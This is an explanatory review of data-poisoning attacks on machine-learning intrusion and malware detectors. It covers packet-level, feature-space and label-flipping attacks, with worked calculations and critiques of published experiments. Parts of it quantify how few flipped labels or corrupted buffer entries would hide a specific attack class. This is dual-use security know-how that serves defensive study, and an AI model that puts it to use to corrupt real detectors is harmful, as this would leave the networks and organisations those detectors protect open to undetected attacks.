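# Poisoning the training data of intrusion and malware detectors: packets, features and labels

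## How security detectors learn, and where their data can be corrupted

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of an attack, and a malware detector judges whether a file is harmful. Older systems of both kinds compare what they inspect with rules or signatures that experts write, so they can detect only threats that somebody has already described. Many newer ones are machine-learning classifiers. A training program fits a statistical model to a large collection of past examples, each marked "benign" or "malicious", and the model then sorts new traffic or files by their resemblance to those examples. Such a model can catch variations on a known attack. But its accuracy depends on its examples, many of which come from outside the organisation that runs the detector, sometimes from the attackers themselves.

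Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program for generating computer worm signatures by sending it suspicious-looking network flows with fake patterns. An attacker can corrupt the data of today's detectors at different stages, by altering the raw packets or files, the numerical features computed from them, or the labels. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) lists these three kinds of attack in its review of earlier work.

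### From packets to a row of numbers

Suppose a laptop requests a web page. A capture tool on the network saves every packet's headers, contents and arrival time to a file. A second program groups the packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. Most detectors work from a short summary of each flow.

Zeek, a widely used network monitor, writes such summaries to a connection log, one line per connection. The manual page for Zeek's *conn.log* explains the entry for a real web request. The connection lasted about a quarter of a second. The requesting machine sent six packets containing 77 bytes of application data, or 397 bytes with headers, and the server replied with four packets containing 295 bytes of application data, or 511 with headers. The line also records the addresses, ports, protocol and a code for how the connection opened and closed,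 but not the contents of the page.

A traffic summary depends on how its fields are defined. Zeek's definition of duration, for example, leaves out trailing packets that carry no new data. Zeek calculates the number of TCP payload bytes from the packets' sequence numbers, and according to its manual, this count can be inaccurate. An attacker who alters packets has to account for such rules, because the changes reach the model only through the summary.

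Next, a feature extractor turns the summary into a feature vector, the row of numbers that is the model's only input. It copies some values and computes others. In the web request above, 908 bytes over ten packets give a mean packet size of 90.8 bytes. Those totals don't reveal the size of the smallest packet, so a detector that uses it needs an extractor that reads the capture directly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset with more than 80 features. *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) uses an extractor that computes 115, many of them running statistics over all recent traffic from one address or between one pair of machines. An extra packet also changes these statistics for the packets that follow it.

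Finally, a person or program labels the row. The training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the operator tests the model on rows held back from training.

### From a program file to a row of numbers

Most large public datasets describe a Windows program by static features, which an extractor can read without running the file. According to *RawMal-TF* (2025), the features in the widely used EMBER format include values from the file's headers, histograms of its bytes, the names, sizes and permissions of its sections, text strings such as web addresses and file paths, and the system functions that the program imports. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files in which each Windows program becomes a vector of 2,568 numbers.

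Here each file yields one row, with no packets to group first. The features still depend on one another. Appending data to a program changes its size, byte histogram and measured randomness at once. An attacker who wants to use the altered program must also make sure it still runs.

### Where the labels come from

Features are calculated, but labels require judgement, and labelling network traffic takes a lot of effort. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) reviews the methods in use. The most common rely on a controlled network. Researchers launch an attack at a known time and label all traffic in that window malicious, or they write programs that imitate office workers and attackers and label the traffic by the program that produced it. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it requires strict control of timing, and the traffic lacks much of the detail of a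 real network. Honeypots, which are decoy machines with no legitimate users, attract real attacks, and researchers can label whatever reaches the monitored services malicious. Other researchers use an existing detection tool to assign the labels, but the new model can then inherit that tool's mistakes. Human analysts still do much of the labelling by hand, and the paper notes that few of them publish their methods.

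Malware labels come mostly from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues collected files on the day they first appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that scans uploaded files with about 70 such products. They scanned each file again at least 30 days later and labeled it benign if no product flagged it, or malicious if five or more products without known business ties did. They discarded the files in between. Without the delay, 6,315 of the malicious files would have been labeled benign, because no product flagged them at first. A malicious file that still went undetected in the second scan would be mislabeled as benign.

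Attackers can also upload files to public scanners. *Trident* (2026) cites research finding that malware developers often submitted early versions of their programs to them and modified the programs until no product raised an alarm. An attacker can also use an upload to place a file in someone's future training set, but without control over its label. NIST gives this situation as its example of a realistic poisoning threat.

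Wrong labels can also come from inside the organisations that train a detector. *BRFID* (2026) studies detectors that several organisations train together. It models the attacker as an insider, or as a participant that was compromised through a supplier and whose labelling process was tampered with.

### Why detectors go back to training

If operators trained a detector once and then left it alone, poisoning would be a risk only at the start. They cannot, because traffic and malware change, a problem known as concept drift. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, point out that harmless change does damage as well: a new service or a shift in users' habits can cause a sharp rise in false alarms. With malware the change is partly deliberate, since authors rewrite their programs to escape detection. Joyce and colleagues found their classifier still accurate on files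 that appeared up to 12 weeks after its training data ended, but weaker on 75 malware families absent from that data. (Malicious files were also much rarer in the second test, which by itself lowers the score they used.)

The usual remedy, according to *Trident*, is for experts to periodically label new samples, add them to the training set and retrain the classifier. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule like this with no retraining and with retraining only when a statistical test detects drift. Across 400 experiments, with four types of model and 20 combinations of malware families, retraining when drift was detected was much more accurate than no retraining and only slightly less accurate than the fixed schedule, and it required far fewer new models.

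Every update also brings in new data, which gives an attacker another chance to corrupt it. *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about periodic retraining, and Spelter and colleagues add that sharing data and models across networks increases the exposure. Some systems keep a small store of old examples and replay them at each update so that the model does not forget earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that one corrupted entry in the store goes into every later update. Retraining less often gives attackers fewer chances, but it does not remove corrupted data already in the store.

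### One flow, three kinds of corruption

A small invented example shows how the kinds of poisoning differ. A malicious flow has five packets of 60, 60, 60, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. Its total size is 3,180 bytes, its mean packet size is 636 bytes and its smallest packet is 60 bytes.

In packet-level poisoning, the attacker changes or adds packets before the extractor runs. The large packets here have no room for padding, because 1,500 bytes is the usual maximum on an Ethernet link. If the attacker pads each of the three small packets by 100 bytes, the total rises to 3,480, the mean to 696 and the minimum to 160. The attacker cannot choose these values independently, because all three follow from the same change.

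In feature-space poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters feature vectors directly. For example, the attacker can change a flow's mean packet size to 696 bytes but leave the old total of 3,180 bytes. No real flow could produce that row, since five packets totalling 3,180 bytes have a mean of 636, and no other whole number of packets gives 696. The training program still accepts the row unless somebody has built in a check. Feature-space poisoning also includes attacks that write consistent values.

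In label flipping the attacker leaves the features alone and changes the recorded class, here from "malicious" to "benign".

| Value in the training row | Original flow | Packet-level | Feature-space | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total bytes | 3,180 | 3,480 | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| Mean packet size | 636 | 696 | 696 | 636 |
| Smallest packet | 60 | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| Label | malicious | malicious | malicious | benign |

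The attacks also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can send traffic through a monitored network, or upload a file to a scanning service, may be able to attempt the packet-level attack or its counterpart for files. Writing feature values requires access to the stored dataset or a role in supplying it. Flipping labels requires access to the labelling process or its results.

These categories sort attacks by what the attacker alters, and one attack can fall under two of them. An attacker who pads the packets of a malicious flow and also labels the flow benign combines packet-level poisoning with label flipping. Many published attacks similarly alter both features and labels.

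### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Poisoning takes place before or during training. Evasion takes place afterwards, when the attacker alters an input so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. Padding the five-packet flow is evasion if the aim is to get it past a trained detector, and poisoning if the aim is to have a future detector learn from it. Researchers do not always separate the two terms. Apruzzese and colleagues, for example, apply "evasion" to any attack that makes a detector pass malicious samples as benign, including attacks on the training data.

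An availability attack aims to make the model fail so broadly, perhaps through a flood of false alarms, that its owner stops using it. An integrity attack aims to cause chosen errors while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact. NIST observes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal an availability attack because they drop so far. The distinction is blurred in this field. *BRFID* describes label flipping that lowers detection of all attacks as an availability attack, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues would count it as an integrity violation because more malicious traffic passes as benign.

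A backdoor is the most selective of these aims. The poisoned model learns to associate a pattern, the trigger, with a class the attacker chooses, and errs only when an input contains that pattern. The attacker therefore has to tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in the traffic or file meant to evade detection.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels and every poisoned example keeps its correct one, so checking the labels does not reveal the poisoning. Chathoth and Lee study an attacker who contributes only benign traffic from devices the attacker controls, with a trigger added, and later adds the same trigger to malicious traffic.

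An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (complete knowledge of the model and its training data) to black-box (almost none), with grey-box covering everything between. Researchers use these terms loosely. Chathoth and Lee call their setting black-box although their attacker knows which features the detector uses, an assumption that NIST lists under grey-box. The attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic in security to assume full control of a detector, because an intruder who had got through that many layers of defence could reach their goal without poisoning anything.

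### Measuring an attack

Three figures describe most results. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of the attacker's test inputs that the poisoned model misclassifies as intended:

ASR = (inputs in S that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class) ÷ (all inputs in S)

The success rate depends on which inputs S includes. Spelter and colleagues define S in one place as the inputs that the model does not already assign to the chosen class, and in their algorithm as all inputs whose true class is a different one. Suppose a weak detector misses 400 of 1,000 malicious flows without a trigger, and adding the trigger makes it miss 300 of the other 600 while it still misses the first 400. The success rate is 50% under the first definition and 70% under the second. Label-flipping studies often have no trigger. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network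 Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts every malicious test sample that the poisoned model classifies as benign, including those that a clean model would also have missed.

Another reason to run the same test on a clean model is that Spelter and colleagues found that unpoisoned detectors also often change their classification when a single feature changes. If a trigger works on a clean model, it is a means of evasion, and only the additional success on the poisoned model is due to the poisoning.

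Loss on clean data is the drop in performance on unaltered test inputs, compared with a model trained without the poison. An attacker planting a backdoor wants this loss to be close to zero. Accuracy alone can hide a serious loss, because if 1% of flows are malicious, a detector that labels every flow benign is still 99% accurate. The test data must also be uncorrupted. The *FGSM* study split off its validation set after the labels had been corrupted, so a defender using that set to choose between models would have judged them against the same false labels.

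The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is corrupted, and it means little without its unit. Spelter and colleagues report working backdoors at 0.001% of the training data, which is ten rows in a million. The *FGSM* study flips 5%, 10% or 15% of the attack-labelled samples only. In a dataset where a fifth of the traffic is malicious, roughly the proportion that *BRFID* gives for one common benchmark, flipping 10% of the attack labels corrupts 2% of all labels. Chathoth and Lee use two rates in one experiment. The first is the share of packets in a capture that they select as points for inserting trigger packets, which is 20%, and the second is the share of the training set that comes from that capture. The rate also depends on whether it counts packets or flows. In a capture of 1,000 flows and 50,000 packets, an attacker who pads three packets in each of ten flows has altered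 1% of the flows but 0.06% of the packets.

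## Label flipping

An attacker can flip labels without creating new packets or files and without knowing how the detector computes its features. Researchers therefore often use label flipping as a baseline for more elaborate attacks, as Chathoth and Lee do.

The attacker needs access to the labels. Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025), in *LFD-IDS*, describe two ways to get it in connected vehicles, which send sensor readings to a cloud service that trains the detector. The attacker can intercept the data on its way to the cloud and change both the readings and the labels, or infect the vehicle software that assigns the labels before transmission. Both routes require the vehicle to send the labels with the data. If the cloud operator assigns the labels instead, the attacker has to compromise the operator's labelling process or mislead it from outside.

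### Which labels to flip

Random flipping produces errors that look much like careless labelling. The attacker picks examples regardless of class or features and reverses their labels, so some malicious flows are labelled benign and some benign flows are labelled malicious. If the detector distinguishes several types of attack, the new label can be any class except the correct one.

One-sided flipping changes malicious labels to benign and leaves benign labels unchanged. It suits an attacker who wants malicious traffic to get through, because it does not also train the detector to raise false alarms. The *FGSM* study described earlier uses one-sided flipping.

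In distance-based flipping, the attacker first trains a model on the clean data and measures how far each example lies from the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs the model classifies as benign from those it classifies as malicious. The attacker then flips the labels of the examples either nearest to the boundary or furthest from it.

All of these methods choose each label separately. Optimised flipping instead searches for the set of flips that together do the most damage, accounting for how training on them will change the model. The attacker therefore has to know, or guess, the training data and the training procedure.

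### How many flips change a decision

A short calculation shows why crude flipping requires an attacker to change many labels. Let *h* be the true probability that an input with certain features is malicious. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because benign and malicious flows sometimes produce the same feature values. If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the best classifier classifies the input as malicious whenever *h* is above one half.

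Suppose the attacker flips labels at random in both classes, at the same rate *r*. An example now carries the label "malicious" if it is malicious and kept its label, or if it is benign and lost it. The probability of a "malicious" label becomes:

h′ = h(1 − r) + (1 − h)r

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives:

h′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(h − ½)

If *r* is below one half, the factor (1 − 2r) is positive, so h′ lies on the same side of one half as *h*. A model with unlimited data would make the same decisions as before, even with 49% of the labels wrong.

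One-sided flipping works sooner. If the attacker changes a share *a* of the malicious labels to benign, the probability of a "malicious" label falls to h(1 − a). The decision turns when this drops below one half, which happens when:

a > 1 − 1/(2h)

If 950 of 1,000 flows with nearly identical features are malicious and 50 are benign, *h* is 0.95, and the attacker has to flip 450 malicious labels, or 47% of them, to make the two classes equal in size. If 600 of the flows are malicious and 400 benign, 100 flips are enough, or 17% of the malicious labels. If every flow is malicious, the attacker has to flip half.

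An operator who considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm can lower the probability threshold *t* above which the detector reports traffic as malicious. The attacker then needs to flip more than 1 − t/h of the malicious labels. With a threshold of 0.2, making the detector miss the first group of flows requires flipping 79% of the malicious labels instead of 47%.

Detectors that name the type of attack can withstand even more random flipping. Suppose there are 15 classes and the attacker spreads the flipped labels of each class evenly over the other 14. If 70% of the labels are wrong, inputs that clearly belong to one class still have the correct label 30% of the time, and each wrong label only 5% of the time. The true class falls behind the others only when more than 14 out of 15 labels are wrong.

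### Why real detectors fail sooner

These thresholds assume unlimited data. Random flips below the threshold do not change the ideal decision, but they make the evidence for it much weaker. If 40% of labels in both classes are flipped, an input with a 0.95 probability of being malicious has only a 0.59 probability of being labeled "malicious". A model that follows the majority label of five such training examples will choose "benign" about 33% of the time, compared with 0.1% before the flips. With 101 such examples, it will do so about 3% of the time. Label flipping therefore harms the detection of rare attacks first, because a detector has few examples of them.

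Some models fit individual labels instead of following the majority. A decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, can keep splitting the training data until every branch ends in a single class. A flipped example then gets its own small branch, and any new flow that reaches that branch gets the wrong label. If the flips are random, the error rate rises roughly in proportion to the flip rate.

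Kone, Toutsop and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Internet of Things Systems*, observed a decline of this kind. They collected traffic from a laboratory network of more than 100 smart cameras, light bulbs and other devices, attacked the network with floods of requests, port scans and intercepted connections, and trained a decision tree to separate normal traffic from abnormal. Its accuracy fell from 98% on the original data to 86%, 74%, 64%, 54% and 50% with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the labels flipped. By the calculation above, an ideal classifier would have lost no accuracy until half the labels were flipped. But flipped labels in the test data would cause a similar decline, so the figures alone do not prove that the tree had memorised the flips.

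An attacker can also do more with the same number of flips by concentrating them on one type of attack. CIC-IDS2017, a widely used public dataset of about 2.8 million flows, includes 5,897 flows from an attack that guesses passwords for SSH, a remote login service, according to *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS* (Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2023). If these flows' features distinguish them from all others, an attacker can hide the whole attack by relabeling just over half of them as benign. That takes about 2,950 flips, or 0.5% of the malicious labels and 0.1% of all labels. The detector's overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

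Wrong labels also do more harm to malware detectors when they are concentrated. Joyce and colleagues avoided 6,315 wrong labels by rescanning files later. That many errors would hardly matter if they were spread evenly over a collection of millions, but they could easily outnumber the correct labels within a single new family. An attacker who manipulated shared malware verdicts could aim for that concentration.

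An attacker who only wants malicious traffic to pass gets more from flipping labels near the decision boundary, but one who wants to maximise overall error does not. In the ambiguous group of 1,000 flows, 600 of them malicious, 100 flips make the detector miss all 600, or six missed attacks per flip. In the clearer group, with 950 malicious flows, the attacker needs 450 flips to hide all 950, or about two per flip. But turning the ambiguous group to "benign" also ends 400 false alarms, so total errors rise by just 200, compared with 900 in the clearer group. In both groups, that is two additional errors per flip.

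### Flips chosen by optimisation

That calculation treats each group of similar inputs separately. Many models instead draw one boundary through all the data, so a flip in one place can change decisions elsewhere. Optimised attacks exploit this. The early work dealt with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes using the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, while allowing some examples on the wrong side at a penalty. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed a correction that makes the SVM more robust.

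Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, then stated the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two levels. For each training example *i*, let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 otherwise, let cᵢ be the cost or risk of that flip, and let C be the budget. The attacker wants to:

- choose z so that the model f_z has the largest possible error on clean data,
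- where f_z is the model that the defender obtains by training on the flipped labels,
- and c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + cₙzₙ ≤ C.

If every flip counts equally, the budget is the number of flips allowed. The attacker chooses which labels to flip at the outer level of the problem, and the defender trains the model at the inner level. Any single flip can change the trained model and therefore the value of every other flip, so an exact solution requires training a new model for each possible combination. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

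They approximated the answer with a method they called ALFA. It looks for a set of flipped labels that the original model fits badly and the retrained model fits well, since such labels will change the model greatly. ALFA alternates between two easier problems, training the SVM with the flips fixed and then choosing the flips that best meet the goal within the budget while the SVM is fixed. It usually converged after five to ten rounds and took about three seconds for 300 examples.

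Xiao and colleagues first compared the strategies on artificial two-dimensional data, flipping 20 of 100 training labels each time. They tested a linear SVM, which draws a straight boundary, and an RBF SVM, which can draw a curved one. The table gives the error rate on 800 clean test examples.

| Data and model | No flips | Random | Nearest to boundary | Furthest from boundary | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
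| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

An experiment on ten real datasets measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM did no better than chance. With the flexible SVM and 300 training examples, optimised flipping needed 4% to 23% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Flipping the furthest examples first needed 7% to 33%, and random flipping 12% to 47%. Flipping the nearest first was by far the least efficient, at 40% to 85%.

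Flipping the nearest examples worked poorly because of how an SVM penalises errors. The model gives each example a score, which is 0 on the boundary and grows with distance from it. A correctly labelled example with a score of 0.1 already incurs a penalty of 0.9, and flipping it raises this to 1.1. An example with a score of 3 incurs no penalty until the attacker flips it, and then incurs 4. Moving the boundary to fit the flipped label can therefore reduce the total penalty much more for the second example than for the first. Xiao and colleagues counted all errors on balanced test data, so their result does not rule out that an attacker could hide particular attacks by flipping a few labels near the boundary.

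The experiments also support the finding that label flipping takes a smaller share of flipped labels when training data is limited. On one dataset, randomly flipping 6% of the labels reduced the flexible SVM to guessing with 100 training examples, but it took 16% with 200 and 23% with 300. The linear SVM was more resistant. With 300 examples, random flipping needed 37% to 48% of the labels, not far below the 50% calculated for unlimited data. Optimisation also had less of an advantage against the linear SVM, and on four of the ten datasets it took more flips than simply flipping the furthest examples.

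A defence against random label errors may help little against errors chosen by an attacker. Xiao and colleagues tried their attack on the more robust SVM that Biggio and colleagues had proposed. The SVM withstood random flips, but its performance still fell badly under the optimised ones.

These results show what a well-informed attacker can do to small models. The training sets had at most 300 examples, none of the ten datasets came from network security or malware, and the attacker knew the training data and the type of model. An attack on a detector with millions of training flows would require a much larger search. Gradients, which estimate how a small change in the training data would affect the model's error, can guide that search. *Adapt-LFA* applies this idea to intrusion detectors for connected devices.

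### Experiments on intrusion detectors

Mohammadian and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments on network traffic. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers to classify flows as "benign" or one of 14 types of attack, using 76 features per flow. They then flipped labels at random within each class, from 10% to 70% in steps of 10%, trying ten random selections at each step. They repeated the experiment on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and with malicious traffic making up between 20% and 80% of the data. On both datasets, accuracy fell from about 97% to 29%.

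The large drop in accuracy that Mohammadian and colleagues report may come from flipped test labels rather than damage to the model. With malicious traffic at 20% of CIC-IDS2017, the clean model was 97.7% accurate. Multiplying this by the share of labels left unflipped gives 87.9% at a flip rate of 10%, 58.6% at 40% and 29.3% at 70%, and the reported accuracies are 88.1%, 58.5% and 29.2%. A model that had learned the true classes despite the flips would produce this pattern if the test labels had been flipped at the same rate as the training labels. Mohammadian and colleagues describe flipping labels in the training set but not how they separated the test data.

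Another of their results suggests that the test labels were corrupted. At a flip rate of 10%, average recall (the share of each class that the model identifies, averaged over the classes) fell from 88% to 38%. Benign flows are so numerous in this dataset that relabelling 10% of them evenly across the attack classes would add about 16,000 to each. Heartbleed, the rarest attack, has 11 real flows. If the test labels were corrupted, nearly everything labelled "Heartbleed" in the test set would be benign, and a model that correctly called it benign would get a recall close to zero for that class. Recall should then improve as the benign share shrinks, and it did, from 38% to 56%. Mohammadian and colleagues say it improved because the model got better at recognising attacks as they became more common.

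The drop to 29% therefore probably largely reflects how many test labels were wrong. By the calculation for 15 classes, evenly spread flips at a rate of 70% would not change the ideal decision for a clear-cut flow. Measuring how much performance a network loses when trained on such labels, especially on rare attacks, requires clean test labels.

Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues studied detectors for connected devices using the Bot-IoT dataset in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021). They concluded that an attacker could manipulate or circumvent detection "with significant probability". Mohammadian and colleagues report that the 2021 study attacked an SVM both by flipping labels at random and by flipping the labels of examples nearest to its boundary first, and that both attacks severely reduced its performance. Since random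 flips also did severe damage, this is not evidence that flips near the boundary were more harmful.

Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, argue that distance-based flips are more challenging than random ones because they target the most influential examples. They trained logistic regression, a random forest, an SVM, a boosted-tree model and an eight-layer neural network on clean data, on data with 20% random flips, and on data with distance-based flips at a threshold of 0.5. The comparison is hard to interpret without the number of distance-based flips, because the threshold could select many more or many fewer than 20% of the examples. The SVM experiments also suggest that the most influential examples may be the distant ones, at least for SVMs.

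### Flipped labels in a detector's memory

In these experiments the detector trains once. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* tests an attacker who can write to the replay buffer, the store of old examples that a continually trained detector reuses, but cannot access the model.

A detector learned eight classes from CIC-IDS2017 in four stages, two classes at a time. After each stage, it stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the flows from each class it had seen in a buffer. The attacker then replaced the label of every stored flow with a different class, picked at random from those in the buffer. With a clean buffer, the final model was 99.95% accurate on all eight classes. With the flipped labels, accuracy fell to about 0.5% at all three buffer sizes.

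The study's summary gives this result "at a 1% budget", but the 1% is the size of the buffer, and the attacker flipped every label in it. The experiment does not show the effect of flipping only a few.

The same detector trained without a buffer also ended at 0.5% accuracy. It had learned the two classes of the last stage and forgotten the rest, and those two classes make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows, or 0.5%. Flipping every stored label therefore reduced accuracy as much as removing the buffer. The two models failed somewhat differently, though, as the poisoned model reached 0.21 on macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, while the model without a buffer reached 0.001.

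The test conditions made the detector unusually dependent on its buffer, because benign traffic appeared only in the first stage and the buffer was the only source of benign examples after that. The study describes this setup as unrealistic and also includes detectors trained with benign traffic in every stage. In this second setup, a detector without a buffer finished at 77% accuracy, although it still missed many attacks. The study did not repeat the label-flipping attack in the second setup, but the fresh benign examples would probably have weakened it.

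The attacker also needed lasting access, because the detector rebuilt its buffer after every stage and the attacker flipped the new contents each time. A buffer that stores 1% of the data holds about 6,800 flows by the last stage. Each flip has a large effect because each stored flow stands in for roughly 100 that the detector no longer has. If the old examples come only from the buffer, the one-sided threshold applies to the buffer alone, and an attacker could hide an old type of attack by relabelling about half of that type's stored flows. For the SSH attack in this dataset, with 3,538 training flows, that would be about 18 entries. No experiment has yet tested such a selective attack on a replay buffer. Flipping the whole buffer is easy to notice, because any operator who tracks accuracy will see the detector fail.

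### Detectors that several organisations train together

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Busnel and Lavaur (2025) explain in *Federated Learning and Network Security* that this is attractive for intrusion detection because organisations can learn from attacks on one another without revealing their traffic. Usually, a central server sends the current model to all participants. Each trains it further on its own labelled data and returns the changed parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. The server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data, and starts another round.

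Each participant therefore controls its own labels, and the server never sees them. A malicious participant can flip labels and then train as instructed. *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes that the resulting updates can be ordinary in size, so a server that limits unusually large updates may not stop them.

In federated learning, averaging the participants' parameters dilutes the attack. If one of ten equal participants flips all its malicious labels, about 10% of the malicious labels in the federation are wrong, well below the 47% or even the 17% in the earlier examples. (*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025) also tests one poisoned participant in ten.) This comparison is only a rough guide, because averaging parameters is not the same as pooling data. It also assumes that all participants see similar traffic. If only the malicious participant has encountered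 a particular attack, it controls all the labels for that attack.

Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) systematically studied label flipping against federated intrusion detectors in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*. They found effects that ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the dataset. They also found that the attacks are hard to counter when participants have different kinds of data. One reason is that an honest participant with unusual traffic may look much like a dishonest one.

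Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, examined federated learning in which intermediate servers combine updates from groups of devices before passing them on. Even a very small number of malicious participants reduced accuracy by 10.53% from its original 95%, mostly in the classes the attackers targeted. How often the malicious devices were available to take part also affected the outcome. A defence that identified all the malicious participants kept accuracy at 95%.

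#### One corrupted participant in three

*BRFID* reports a case in which the shared detector was barely affected. Three participants divided up the CIC-IDS2017 data so that each had a different mix of attacks. Each trained a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on every flow. The server combined the trees, without any averaging, into one forest of 300 that classified flows by majority vote.

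One participant flipped 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of its labels and so contributed 100 corrupted trees beside 200 honest ones.

| Labels flipped by the attacker | Accuracy of the shared forest | Accuracy of the attacker's own forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The shared forest was so stable because its trees vote. Even if all 100 corrupted trees classify a malicious flow as benign, at least 51 of the 200 honest trees must make the same mistake to form a majority. The attacker can therefore only change the outcome for flows that more than a quarter of the honest trees already get wrong, and there are very few of these because the honest forests are so accurate. A federation that averages parameters has no vote, and *BRFID* predicts that it would do worse but leaves the test to future work.

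The attacker's own forest also lost little accuracy at flip rates of 20% and 40%, largely as the earlier calculation predicts. At 60% it was still 84% accurate, which is harder to explain. In the paper's formula, the attacker flips randomly chosen labels in both classes, and flipping more than half of them should reverse most of the forest's decisions and push its accuracy well below 50%. A loss of about 16 percentage points would make more sense if the attacker had flipped only malicious labels, because malicious flows make up about a fifth of the traffic and the forest would still classify the benign ones correctly.

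*BRFID* proposes detecting the attacker by their model's loss of accuracy. The server would keep its own test set, run each participant's model on it separately and flag any that did much worse than the others. The paper suggests that this would expose the attacker at flip rates of 40% or more, but it did not build or test such a detector, and its figures come from a single simulation. At a flip rate of 20%, the attacker's forest was only about 0.1 percentage points less accurate than a clean one, a gap that differences between honest participants could easily hide. The method would also be weak against an attacker who relabels a single type of attack. Hiding the SSH attack completely would lower the accuracy of that participant's model by about 0.2 percentage points if the participant's traffic resembled the dataset as a whole. The server would therefore have to compare accuracy on each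 type of attack separately, using a test set with enough correctly labelled examples of every type.

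## Feature-space poisoning of intrusion detectors

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to flows already in the detector's training set. An attacker who can write feature vectors can also add flows that never took place or alter the features of real ones, and can choose the values that change the model most.

The attacker has to get rows into the training set. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out that attackers usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, for example through honeypots that collect malware. Writing the rows directly, instead of sending files or packets, requires breaking into the server that stores them, exchanging flow records as a dishonest partner, or controlling the program that extracts the features. Researchers have studied attackers who use this access to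 hide one new threat, gradually shift the boundary between normal and malicious, or plant a backdoor.

### Malicious flows stored as benign

Apruzzese and colleagues model an intruder who has compromised a company's network and plans to infect more machines with new malware. The intruder cannot interact with the intrusion detector but has full access to the server that stores the detector's training data, and knows that the company retrains the detector periodically. Before spreading the malware, the intruder adds rows describing the malware's traffic to the training data and labels them benign.

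The experiment used a public collection of more than 20 million flows, some from machines infected with seven families of botnet malware, which gives an attacker remote control of infected computers. Apruzzese's doctoral thesis, *Security Analytics and Machine Learning for Cyber Detection*, describes the same experiment and identifies the collection as CTU-13, from the Czech Technical University in Prague. Its families are Neris, Rbot, Virut, Menti, Murlo, NSIS.ay and Sogou, although the thesis leaves out Sogou because it has so few malicious flows. For each family, the researchers trained a random forest, a neural network and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which judges a flow by the labels of the most similar training flows. Every training set was 85% benign flows and 15% malicious flows.

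To imitate new malware, the researchers increased the duration of existing malicious flows by one to five seconds, their size by up to 1,024 bytes and their packet count by up to ten. They labelled the altered flows benign, added some of them to each training set and retrained the detectors. The thesis gives the average share of altered flows that each type of detector caught.

| Detector | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
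|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 88.3% | 26.4% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 27.8% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 86.1% | 23.9% |

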